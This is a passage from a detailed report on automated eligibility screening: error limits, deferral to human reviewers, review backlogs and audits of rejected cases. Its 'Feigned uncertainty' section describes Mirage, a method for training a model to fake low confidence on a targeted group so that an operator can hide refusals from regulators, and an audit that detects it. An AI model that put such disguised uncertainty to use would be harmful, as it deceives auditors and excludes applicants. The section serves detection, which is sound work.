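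Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can, in general, guarantee each person her own limit. An agency that kept dividing its groups to get there would need many known eligible people exactly like her, and it usually has none.

Limiting wrongful rejections to 2% of eligible people restricts how many of them the gate can reject, but it does not give each applicant a 2% risk. Once the agency has fixed the model and the cut-off, an ordinary scoring model gives the same record the same result every time. Someone like Buhle Sibya, whose bank record shows a deposit for her mother's burial, would therefore face either no risk of automatic rejection or certain rejection. If the gate rejected her, applying again with the same record would not help, so she would still need a way to correct the record or reach a person.

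The limit also applies to each decision separately, so a monthly check that wrongly rejects different people each time can affect far more than 2% of eligible recipients over a year.

### Finding people who are known to be eligible

A list of people the agency has already approved is the most convenient calibration sample, but also the most dangerous. In the worked example, the old gate approved 57,000 eligible people and rejected 3,000. If a new gate's cut-off is set using only the approved group, the gate will reject 2% of that group, or 1,140 people. If the new model also gives low scores to the 3,000 people the old gate rejected, it will reject them too. The true wrongful-rejection rate would then be 4,140 out of 60,000, or 6.9%, while the agency would document a limit of 2%.

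The sample therefore has to include the right proportion of eligible people whom the old gate would have rejected. Successful appeals alone won't provide that proportion, so the agency has to investigate a random sample of rejected cases. This costs money, but it is the only step that can reveal the eligible people the agency has been missing.

Investigators' mistakes can make the cut-off too low or too high. If they wrongly classify 20 of the 999 people as eligible, and those 20 have the lowest scores, the cut-off will be so low that the gate rejects hardly any eligible applicants. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows how to correct for this. The opposite mistake is more harmful. If investigators trust a false employment record and wrongly classify eligible people as ineligible, those people drop out of the sample, the cut-off rises, and the gate keeps rejecting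 people like them.

The sample also has to resemble future applicants, or the 2% limit may no longer hold. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) gives a way to adjust when the mix of known case types changes, but an agency has to collect a new sample if it faces a type of applicant it has never sampled.

Repeat applications can make a sample look larger than it is. If one family supplies ten of the 999 cases, those cases may all score low for the same reason. Including each family only once avoids this.

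### Screening tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that it matters a great deal which group the limit applies to. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, used 15 datasets from areas such as credit, fraud and medicine. In each, one answer was rarer than the other, sometimes much rarer. Conformal prediction lists the answers it cannot rule out for each case, and the system abstains unless exactly one remains. With a single 10% limit on ruling out the true answer, the system kept the true answer for only 30.5% of the rarer cases. Separate limits for the two answers raised this to 92.2%, but abstentions rose from 12.5% to 38.3% of cases.

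In data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, separate limits raised the figure for people who defaulted from 57.7% to 90.3%. Lenders want to reject defaulters, so this result concerns wrongful acceptances. The same problem can hurt eligible people when few applicants qualify. If only 5% are eligible, a gate that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time and meets a 10% limit on the overall error rate.

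*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) tested limits on software that checks passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a plain background. When the software is unsure, it asks for another photo. The table gives averages across the individual checks.

| Method | Compliant checks wrongly failed | Checks leading to a retake |
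|---|---|---|
| Original software | 14.5% | 0% |
| Added scoring model, no abstention | 4.8% | 0% |
| Separate conformal limits | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| One tuned confidence cut-off | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned cut-offs | 1.5% | 7.3% |

The tuned cut-offs led to fewer wrongful rejections and fewer retakes, so conformal limits are not always the most accurate option. Their advantage is that the operator can state the limit in advance. Most of the improvement over the original software came from the added scoring model, which may have benefited from the artificial test photos because each broke exactly one of the 14 requirements.

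Combining the checks was much harder. The test set had no fully compliant photos, but 69 met all 14 requirements that the software checked and failed only a separate rule on head size. The system rejected 68 of them and asked for a retake of the other. These photos were unlike the training data, so the result does not give a reliable rejection rate, but it shows how a gate can wrongly reject people when failing any one of 14 checks is enough.

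Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova also tried dividing a 10% error limit equally among the checks. Each check then needed at least 139 photos that broke its requirement, and even the check with the most such photos usually had fewer. The system with separate limits asked for a retake of every photo. A benefits agency with 14 checks and a total limit of 2% would need 699 known eligible people for each check. It could avoid this by giving each applicant a single score and applying the recipe once. The score could be the applicant's lowest result on any check, after all results are put on a common scale. The agency would then need only 49 known eligible people for a limit that holds on average.

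Hiring studies often limit the share of shortlisted people who are unqualified, rather than the share of qualified people who are rejected. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) tested a screening tool on 1,500 recruitment records and kept the unqualified share of its shortlist close to a 20% target. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) also limits mistakes among the people selected. Such a limit helps employers avoid wasted interviews, but a tool that shortlisted ten people, eight of them qualified, would meet the 20% target even if it had rejected 200 other qualified applicants.

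A language model's result for an applicant can depend on who else is in the prompt. When *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked four models to compare two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. An employer who sets a limit should therefore present calibration résumés the same way as real ones, for example by scoring each résumé alone. The study also recommends calibrating these tools on the employer's own job profiles.

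In content moderation, *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) chose the two cut-offs that needed the least human review while wrongly allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of other posts. This is a sensible goal for a platform, but cut-offs that only just meet the limits on one sample may exceed them on new data, as happened in about half of Tong and colleagues' simulations.

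Without a limit, a gate can reject many eligible cases while its accuracy looks good. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested language models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. In one review they were 94% accurate but missed 33% of the relevant papers, although the sample was small and the plausible range was 0% to 47%. In two others they missed 35% and 66%. A research team that already knew of 49 relevant papers, chosen without the model's help, could have set a 2% limit before letting the model discard anything.

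## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

A limit on wrongful rejections helps eligible applicants only if something useful happens to the cases the gate no longer rejects. A reviewer who receives a case marked "low confidence" gets the same file the model could not decide, with no indication of what to check.

### What an abstention should say

The gate should state why it abstained, because the cause determines the next step.

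| Why the gate abstained | What it should pass on | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing | "No payslip for March" | Ask the applicant |
| Two records conflict | Both entries, with their dates and sources | Check another source that does not copy from either |
| The case is unfamiliar | The unusual feature, such as eight months without wage records | Send it to an experienced reviewer |
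| The file is complete but the case is close | The rule in doubt and the facts on each side | Send it to any trained reviewer |

If an application is missing the March payslip, a reviewer can only guess the applicant's wage, so the gate should ask the applicant for the payslip before sending the case to staff. The software can test whether the payslip would make a difference by running the case with the lowest and highest plausible wages. If the verdict is the same, the agency can decide immediately without writing to the applicant.

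Simple checks are a safer source of reasons than a language model's own explanation, which may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A short program can list missing documents or flag a tax record that shows a job the applicant says ended in May.

Recorded reasons also help the agency find faults in its data. If half of one month's conflicts involve the same employer, the agency can contact that employer instead of questioning each of its former workers.

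### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting skin cancers without pigment and would normally pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

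Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the training loss counts the model's errors on cases it decides and the reviewer's errors on cases it passes on. They proved that abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a model is 70% confident about each of two applicants. One is a seasonal worker, and reviewers get such cases right 90% of the time because they can phone the employer. The other has income from several countries, and reviewers get those cases right only 60% of the time. A confidence threshold treats the two alike, whereas learning to defer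 sends only the seasonal worker's case to a reviewer.

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together so that the model can specialise. If reviewers judge one large group perfectly, a simple model can concentrate on everyone else. But Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that such a model will be worst at the cases it normally passes to reviewers. If half the reviewers are ill one week, it may have to decide those cases anyway. This is a serious objection at a benefits gate, where staff numbers change and the hardest cases often belong to people with unusual records.

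Alves and colleagues therefore train two models separately. One predicts the correct decision, and the other predicts how likely each reviewer is to get a case right. A third program then assigns the cases to minimise the weighted total of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. It can weight wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances differently, and the agency can change the workloads without retraining either model. In tests on fraud alerts, the method cut the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts were simulated, though, and real reviewers may make less predictable mistakes.

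The method needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and the correct answer. If an agency lacked the correct answers and used the reviewers' decisions instead, reviewers would appear never to be wrong, and the model would learn to defer far too often.

Reviewers also change. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that in most research on deferral, the rule is learned in advance from old data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) says its analysis does not cover changes in reviewers' behaviour and availability. An agency that hires new staff or adopts a new benefit rule should therefore expect to update its deferral rule.

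### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose a gate receives 10,000 cases a week and abstains on 15% of them, sending 1,500 to human reviewers. Ten reviewers who each complete 120 cases a week can clear 1,200, so the queue grows by 300 a week.

| End of week | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Under 2 days |
| 10 | 3,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| 17 | 5,100 | About 30 days |
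| 52 | 15,600 | 13 weeks |

A deadline can turn this backlog into denials. Suppose the agency closes any case that nobody has reviewed within 30 days. From about week 17, staff still review 1,200 cases a week, but the other 300 lapse. If 40% of the uncertain cases are eligible, 120 eligible people a week lose their claims without anyone opening their files. Extending the deadline to 60 days would postpone the first lapses to about week 34, but 300 cases a week would still lapse after that, because arrivals would still exceed reviews by 300.

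These 300 cases are silent exclusions. The model did not reject any of them, so a count of its errors would leave them out, and the agency's records might show only that they had expired. Blue Glacier's bid, which expired in quarantine, was probably a silent exclusion too.

The agency could approve lapsed cases instead. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from two advocacy organisations, suggests that agencies consider this when they cannot review decisions in time. With the earlier costs of 1,000 for a wrongful rejection and 400 for a wrongful acceptance, approving the 300 cases would cost 72,000 a week and rejecting them would cost 120,000. Approval costs less whenever more than about 29% of the lapsed cases are eligible. As with other automatic approvals, the agency should check a sample afterwards.

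It would be better to stop the queue from growing. Thirteen reviewers could handle 1,560 cases a week but would need 50 weeks to clear a backlog of 3,000. Fifteen could clear it in ten weeks. Stating the reason for each abstention might also be enough to stop the growth. If 600 of the 1,500 weekly cases only lack a document, the gate can request it automatically. If 400 applicants send documents that settle their cases, staff have 1,100 cases left to review, which is within their capacity.

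The gate can also consider the review backlog when deciding whether to abstain. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the system compares the expected cost of a wrong answer from the model with the full cost of a review, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. The longer the queue, the less reliable the model must be on a case before the system defers it. When the queue is full, the system always uses the model's answer.

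Adjusting the thresholds to the length of the review queue makes sense for the mathematics and medical exam questions that Saketos and colleagues used in their tests. At a benefits gate, however, it would make an applicant's chance of automatic rejection depend on how busy the office was when she applied. An agency could avoid this by lowering the threshold for automatic approval when the queue is long, without raising the one for automatic rejection.

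Their method also helps keep errors from staying hidden. The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only when a reviewer finishes a case. After a few lucky successes, a simple system might rate the model as reliable on that type of case and stop sending those cases to reviewers, which would leave the mistake undetected. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy. Over a run of 50,000 cases, their formula estimates accuracy at only 7% after five correct answers out of five, and at 88% after 100 out of 100. The system keeps sending cases to reviewers until there is enough evidence to stop.

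### Reviewers who make mistakes

Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, as did the cost rule in the earlier example. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer decides wrongly, whether or not the applicant is eligible. A review then costs

*c* + *q*[*pR* + (1 − *p*)*A*],

where *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *p* is the probability that the applicant is eligible, and *R* and *A* are the costs of a wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance. The gate should reject automatically if *pR* is less than this. Moving every term with *p* to the left gives

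*p*[(1 − *q*)*R* + *qA*] < *c* + *qA*,

so the rejection threshold is

(*c* + *qA*) / [(1 − *q*)*R* + *qA*].

The gate should decide more cases itself when reviewers are less reliable. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, the rejection threshold rises from 2% with perfect reviewers to (20 + 40) / (900 + 40), or about 6.4%. The acceptance threshold falls from 95% to [(1 − *q*)*A* − *c*] / [(1 − *q*)*A* + *qR*], which is 340/460, or about 74%.

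The higher rejection threshold comes mostly from reviewers approving ineligible people. If that were their only mistake, the threshold would be 5.8%, compared with 2.2% if their only mistake were rejecting eligible people. Most people with a low probability of being eligible are ineligible, so reviewing them creates many chances to approve someone by mistake. An agency should therefore measure the two kinds of reviewer error separately before it uses the formula to justify more automatic rejections.

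In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, the three-way rule sends the same 3,000 people to reviewers, who wrongly reject 120 of them and wrongly accept 180. These mistakes raise the total cost from 122,000 to 314,000, which is still well below the 522,000 for the best single cut-off. They cost an average of 64 per reviewed case, more than three times as much as the review itself. If spending twice as long on each case halved the mistakes, it would cost an extra 20 per case and save 32.

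### How people respond when a model abstains

Simulations of people and models working together often assume that reviewers will decide deferred cases as they would without a model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* with 198 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person looked at 80 wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred and judged whether each contained an animal. For a quarter of the photographs, the screen showed only that the model had deferred. For the rest, it showed only the model's prediction, both, or neither.

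People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when told neither that nor the model's prediction. The researchers suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

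The experiment also suggests that reviewers' error rates vary with the kind of case. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Individual volunteers were about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs from the same project. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the researchers chose deferred photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. But an agency that tests its reviewers on ordinary files will probably underestimate their mistakes on deferred ones. If reviewers got 40% of cases wrong, reviewing the group with a 40% chance of being eligible would cost more than approving everyone in it.

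Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. A later experiment with medical staff had different results. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

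Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 predictions that the researchers selected because the model was only 10% accurate on them. The table covers the clinicians' decisions on those 28 items.

| | No AI | Saw the bad predictions | Saw that the model deferred |
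|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% in relative terms, while the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. For a patient who needs the treatment, missing it resembles a wrongful rejection, and average accuracy largely conceals such errors.

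Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all passed a test question on what deferral meant. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Participants in the wildlife experiment answered only one question per photograph, so no other predictions could draw their attention away.

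The clinicians knew that no real patient depended on their answers. They all judged the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also picked the bad predictions by hand, and a real system would let more of them through.

An eligibility check with several criteria is more like the hospital task. If the screen shows that the model has confirmed an applicant's age and address but leaves her income blank, a reviewer may think she failed the income test. A message such as "Income not checked because the March payslip is missing" would be harder to misread. Neither experiment gave people a reason for the deferral, so an agency should test such messages on its own staff. On the evidence so far, it should also hide the model's tentative verdict from reviewers.

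### Why oversight often fails in benefits agencies

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that putting a person at the end of an automated process often provides little protection. They cite research in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's accuracy even after training, and often followed bad advice despite signs it was wrong. Another study found that people followed an algorithm more closely when its advice matched a stereotype. In benefits appeals, hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. Some have no other basis for a decision, because the algorithm's score has replaced the criteria they used before.

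Careful review also uses up some of the staff time that agencies often buy these systems to save. A manager who wants to keep the savings can make the reviews shorter. If each of the ten reviewers in the queue example spends 30 hours a week on cases, a weekly load of 120 cases per reviewer allows 15 minutes per case. Clearing all 1,500 cases would leave 12 minutes for each. With the earlier costs, the faster pace would still be better than letting 300 cases a week lapse into denials, unless it pushed the reviewers' error rate from 10% to above about 20%. An agency can measure the error rate by mixing old cases with known answers into the reviewers' work.

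Giving reviewers more time helps little if they lack the authority to change the result. *Rethinking the Loop* recommends stating whether staff can overrule the system completely or only adjust its result by a certain margin. A caseworker who can add at most two hours of home care a week cannot correct an error of ten hours. Staff also need to know that their managers will not punish them for working slowly or disagreeing with the software.

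Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the model, including the information the applicant originally entered, because a reviewer who can see only the faulty record will usually repeat the mistake. In the first rollout of Britain's Child Benefit checks, for example, staff suspended payments based on the travel data alone.

When the reviewer sees the model's output also matters. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which an algorithm's mistakes had less influence on people who had made their own judgement first. This fits the wildlife experiment, where people did best without the model's prediction. The software could prompt the reviewer to record her decision before it shows her anything from the model.

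When a model makes the same error consistently, such as underestimating how much care people with cerebral palsy need, the agency should correct the model instead of expecting caseworkers to catch every case. Managers should also investigate if staff suddenly overrule the model less often, since reviewers may have stopped checking its decisions.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not show which kinds of oversight work best in benefits agencies. Their advice on time, authority and evidence is sensible, but no agency has shown how many wrongful rejections it would prevent.

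### Feigned uncertainty

An operator can also misuse abstention to avoid people it does not want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" instead of refusing them. The lender then sends them through a complicated, demanding review, which drives many away. Regulators see few refusals, and the lender appears cautious.

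The researchers built a training method called Mirage to show that this is possible. The operator first trains an ordinary model, then trains it further to give nearly equal probabilities to each answer for people in the targeted group, with a small advantage for the correct one. In the credit test, the target was 60% for the correct answer and 40% for the wrong one. The model still picks the right answer for most people in the group, but its confidence is low enough to trigger an abstention.

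That test targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up about 2% of the data. After the extra training, the model's accuracy was almost unchanged, at 91.8% overall and 93.7% within the group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Checking calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model was right about 94% of the time in the targeted group but its confidence was only about 60%. Confidential Guardian, the researchers' auditing method, sorts test cases into bands by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. In the credit test, the gap in the affected band was about 11 percentage points. The gap was probably this small because the band also included applicants about whom the model was genuinely uncertain. Averaged over all bands, the gap was only about 3 points,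 so an auditor should look at each band separately.

Lenders are unlikely to hand over their models for such an audit. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a particular model, so it cannot swap in another later. It then proves that this model produced the probabilities for the auditor's test cases and that the gap in every band is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

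For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so an audit of 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a much larger model that estimates age from photos of faces, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or more than five weeks for 10,000 cases.

The audit works only if the test cases include enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed members of the group from the test data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. In the credit test, a random sample of 1,000 borrowers would contain only about 22 people from the group, and an auditor might not know which group to look for. At a benefits gate, the auditor would also need investigators to establish which test applicants were eligible.

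A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since careless training can also produce poor calibration. An operator can also pass the audit and still treat some groups unfairly. It could collect so little information about a group that even a well-calibrated model would be uncertain about its members. It could also use a well-calibrated model but make some groups wait longer for a review. To detect this, an auditor would have to follow cases after the model abstains and compare how long people in each group wait, how many give up, and how many the reviewers approve.

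## Measuring errors among rejected cases

To set a cut-off, limit wrongful rejections and decide when to trust a reviewer, an operator needs to know how many rejected people were eligible. It cannot learn this from accepted cases, however many it has.

### Selective labels and the feedback loop

The problem of selective labels, where the true answer is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through, also arises outside lending. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that an employer observes job performance only for candidates it hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court that wants to predict who will miss a hearing learns nothing from defendants it keeps in jail, because they cannot miss one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists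 further examples from medical testing, child welfare, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

If an agency tests its gate only on accepted cases, the wrongful-rejection rate will always come out as zero. In the first worked example, the gate accepted 57,000 eligible people and rejected 3,000. The agency knows only about the 57,000, so the gate appears to have accepted every eligible applicant.

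Measuring only accepted people also hides errors when an agency compares groups. Equality of opportunity, a common fairness test, requires a decision-maker to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the measured gap between groups is always zero if the test uses only accepted people. A gate could reject half the qualified people in one group and none in the other, and still pass the test.

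Retraining can make a mistake permanent. Suppose 1,000 seasonal workers apply, 400 of them are eligible, and the first model rejects them all. If the agency records every rejection as "ineligible", the next model learns that no seasonal worker qualifies. If the agency leaves rejected cases out of the training data, the next model has no seasonal workers to learn from and must extrapolate from other people's records. Either way, the next model may well reject eligible seasonal workers again.

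In an example from Chien and colleagues, 70% of a group would repay a loan, but the records wrongly show 40% of those good borrowers as defaulters, so the group's recorded repayment rate is 42%. A lender that requires at least 50% rejects the whole group and never collects the data that would correct the figure.

A temporary change of policy can have the same effect. When Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that tightened its approval rule once, in the first round, every later model rejected everyone in one group. Again, the lender could not see the damage in its data, where the final model ranked applicants slightly better than a model without the change.

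### Answers that exist and outcomes that never happen

Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish between labels that exist but are hidden and labels that exist only if the decision-maker says yes. An investigator can still establish a rejected applicant's income last March from her payslips, but nobody can establish how well a company would have performed a contract it never won.

| Rejected case | What an investigator can check | What never happens |
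|---|---|---|
| Benefit applicant | Income and household at the time of the claim | Nothing relevant to eligibility |
| Web page | Whether the text meets the developer's criteria | Nothing relevant to eligibility |
| Bid | Whether it met the mandatory requirements | Performance of the contract |
| Loan applicant | Income and existing debts | Repayment of the loan |
| Job applicant | Qualifications and experience | Performance in the job |

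A buyer can often identify wrongful rejections without knowing how the rejected bidders would have performed, by defining the error more narrowly. If a gate only checks that bids are complete, a wrongful rejection is a complete bid that the gate rejected, and anyone with the bid and the solicitation can recognise one. A lender can't do this because it wants to predict repayment, which it can't observe for applicants it rejected.

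Expert opinion is sometimes the best available substitute for an outcome that can't be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors can observe a patient's recovery. It uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. A buyer could likewise ask engineers how a rejected supplier would probably have performed. But if the engineers share the gate's bias against small firms, their guesses will confirm its mistakes.

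The facts of rejected cases become harder to check as employers close, banks archive statements and applicants move, so an agency should investigate these cases within weeks.

### Drawing a reject sample

Where the truth can be checked, the most reliable method is a reject sample, a random sample of rejected cases that people re-examine. An agency could draw one as follows:

1. It lists every rejection in a given period, including cases that lapsed in a queue or that a filter blocked.
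2. It selects cases from the list with random numbers, so that nobody can choose the easy ones.
3. Investigators establish whether each person was eligible. They don't see the model's score, and they look for evidence beyond the records that the gate used.
4. The agency calculates the share of sampled rejections that were wrong and a margin of error.
5. It reopens the cases it got wrong.

The gate in the first worked example rejected 39,000 people. Suppose investigators check 300 of them and find that 23 were eligible. The estimated share of rejections that were wrong is 23/300, or 7.7%, which implies about 3,000 wrongful rejections.

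For a sample of *n* cases with an observed share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is three percentage points here. An exact calculation, which works better for small counts, gives a range of roughly 5% to 11%, or about 1,900 to 4,400 people. That is a wide range, but it is enough to rule out a claim that the gate makes almost no mistakes.

To find the wrongful-rejection rate, the agency also needs to know how many eligible people it accepted. If it accepted 57,000, it wrongly rejected an estimated 2,990 of 59,990 eligible people, or 5.0%, with a range of about 3.2% to 7.2%. Many agencies already check samples of accepted cases for overpayments, so they may have this number.

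The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of rejections. A sample of 300 is nearly as informative about 3.9 million rejections as about 39,000, so large programmes have little excuse for not drawing one. But cutting the margin from three percentage points to one takes about nine times as many cases, or roughly 2,700.

If a thorough investigation costs 100, investigating the sample of 300 costs 30,000. At the earlier cost of 1,000 each, the 3,000 wrongful rejections cost society 3 million. The sample would pay for itself if it led to a repair that prevented 30 of them.

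Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If 1% of rejections were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no wrong rejections about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Under the "rule of three", if *n* sampled cases contain no errors, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 300, that is 1%, or 390 of 39,000 rejected people. To rule out more than 39 wrongful rejections at the same confidence, an agency would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding one.

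Small groups need separate samples. If seasonal workers make up 7% of rejections, the 300 cases will include about 21 of them. Even if all 21 were rejected correctly, up to 13% of all rejections of seasonal workers could be wrong.

Investigators make mistakes too, and these matter most when errors are rare. Suppose they overlook 10% of the eligible people and wrongly classify 2% of the ineligible ones as eligible. If the true wrong share of rejections is 7.7%, they will report 8.8% on average. If it is 1%, they will report 2.9%, almost three times too many. Let *m* be the share of eligible people they overlook and *f* the share of ineligible people they wrongly classify as eligible. The corrected estimate is

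(reported share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

The agency can estimate *m* and *f* by having a second team investigate some of the same cases more thoroughly.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software discarded, and the elusion rate is the share that are relevant. Even with a low rate, the software can miss a large share of the relevant documents. If it finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million others with an elusion rate of 1%, it has missed another 10,000, or half of the total.

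### Sampling more cases near the threshold

Wrongful rejections are usually more common among people who scored just below the cut-off, so a simple random sample of rejected cases consists mostly of people whom the gate rejected correctly. An agency can get a better estimate for the same money by sampling borderline cases more heavily.

Suppose 9,000 of the 39,000 rejected people scored close to the threshold and the other 30,000 scored far below it. The agency checks 150 people from each group.

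| | Near the threshold | Far below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 9,000 | 30,000 | 39,000 |
| Cases checked | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Wrong rejections found | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Rejections that each checked case represents | 60 | 200 | |
| Estimated wrongful rejections | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |

The agency has to weight each case by the number of rejections it represents. Otherwise, it would conclude from 43 errors in 300 cases that 14.3% of rejections were wrong, nearly twice the correct figure of 7.7%.

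The margin of error falls from about 1,180 people to about 930. A plain random sample would need roughly 480 cases to reach the same margin. The agency also has 40 borderline mistakes to study instead of the handful a plain sample would contain.

Every rejected case needs some chance of being selected for checking, and the agency has to know what that chance was. Checking only borderline cases would miss errors because a false employment record can give an eligible person a very low score. The 600 people in the second column are the ones whom neither abstention nor a review of uncertain cases would reach.

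### The audit of food-aid denials

The United States audits denials by sampling them in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), its main food-aid programme. Every month, each state draws a sample of its decisions to deny an application or to suspend or end a household's benefits. Federal regulations require that every household subject to review have an equal or known chance of selection (eCFR, *Sampling*). A state with at least 5,000 of these decisions a month normally reviews 800 a year, or 680 if it agrees not to challenge an unfavourable result because of the sample size. States with the fewest decisions review 150 a year.

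Reviewers check whether the case file supports the reason the state gave the household. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, they may contact the household or another source if the file doesn't settle the matter. If they still can't verify the reason, the denial counts as invalid. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Review Handbook* (2024) applies the same rule to a denial with no documentation. A missing record therefore counts against the agency, whereas the deleted filter log in the Blue Glacier dispute counted against the bidder.

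Reviewers also check deadlines, procedures and the wording of the notice. In one of the handbook's examples, a household doesn't send proof of its income, and the state denies the application on a Friday. The denial is invalid because the 30-day limit ran out over a holiday weekend and the state should have waited until Tuesday.

The Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) is the share of sampled decisions with an error of any of these kinds. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports the national rates up to fiscal 2023 in *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* and the 2024 rate in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The 2025 rate comes from *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), a table on the North Carolina health department's website.

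| Fiscal year | National CAPER |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 23% |
| 2017 | 29% |
| 2018 | 38% |
| 2019 | 34% |
| 2020 and 2021 | No data because of the pandemic |
| 2022 | 44% |
| 2023 | 44.5% |
| 2024 | 43.8% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

In fiscal 2023, reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in only 17% of cases and "insufficient" in another 2%. Problems with notices and timing were at least as common. For example, 18% of notices contained inaccurate information, 15% were unclear or not specific enough, and states acted late in 13% of cases.

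The CAPER covers only households that a state turned down or cut off, whether or not they were eligible, and it counts a badly worded letter as an error even if the decision was right. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) misread the rate when it wrote that, in places with a rate above 50%, states had wrongly denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants.

The 17% is closer to the share of rejected households that were eligible, but it could be too high or too low. If a state rejects a household for missing an interview it attended, the denial counts as an error even if the household's income was also too high. The audit can also miss eligible applicants. FRAC points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records a failure to complete it, and the audit treats the denial as proper.

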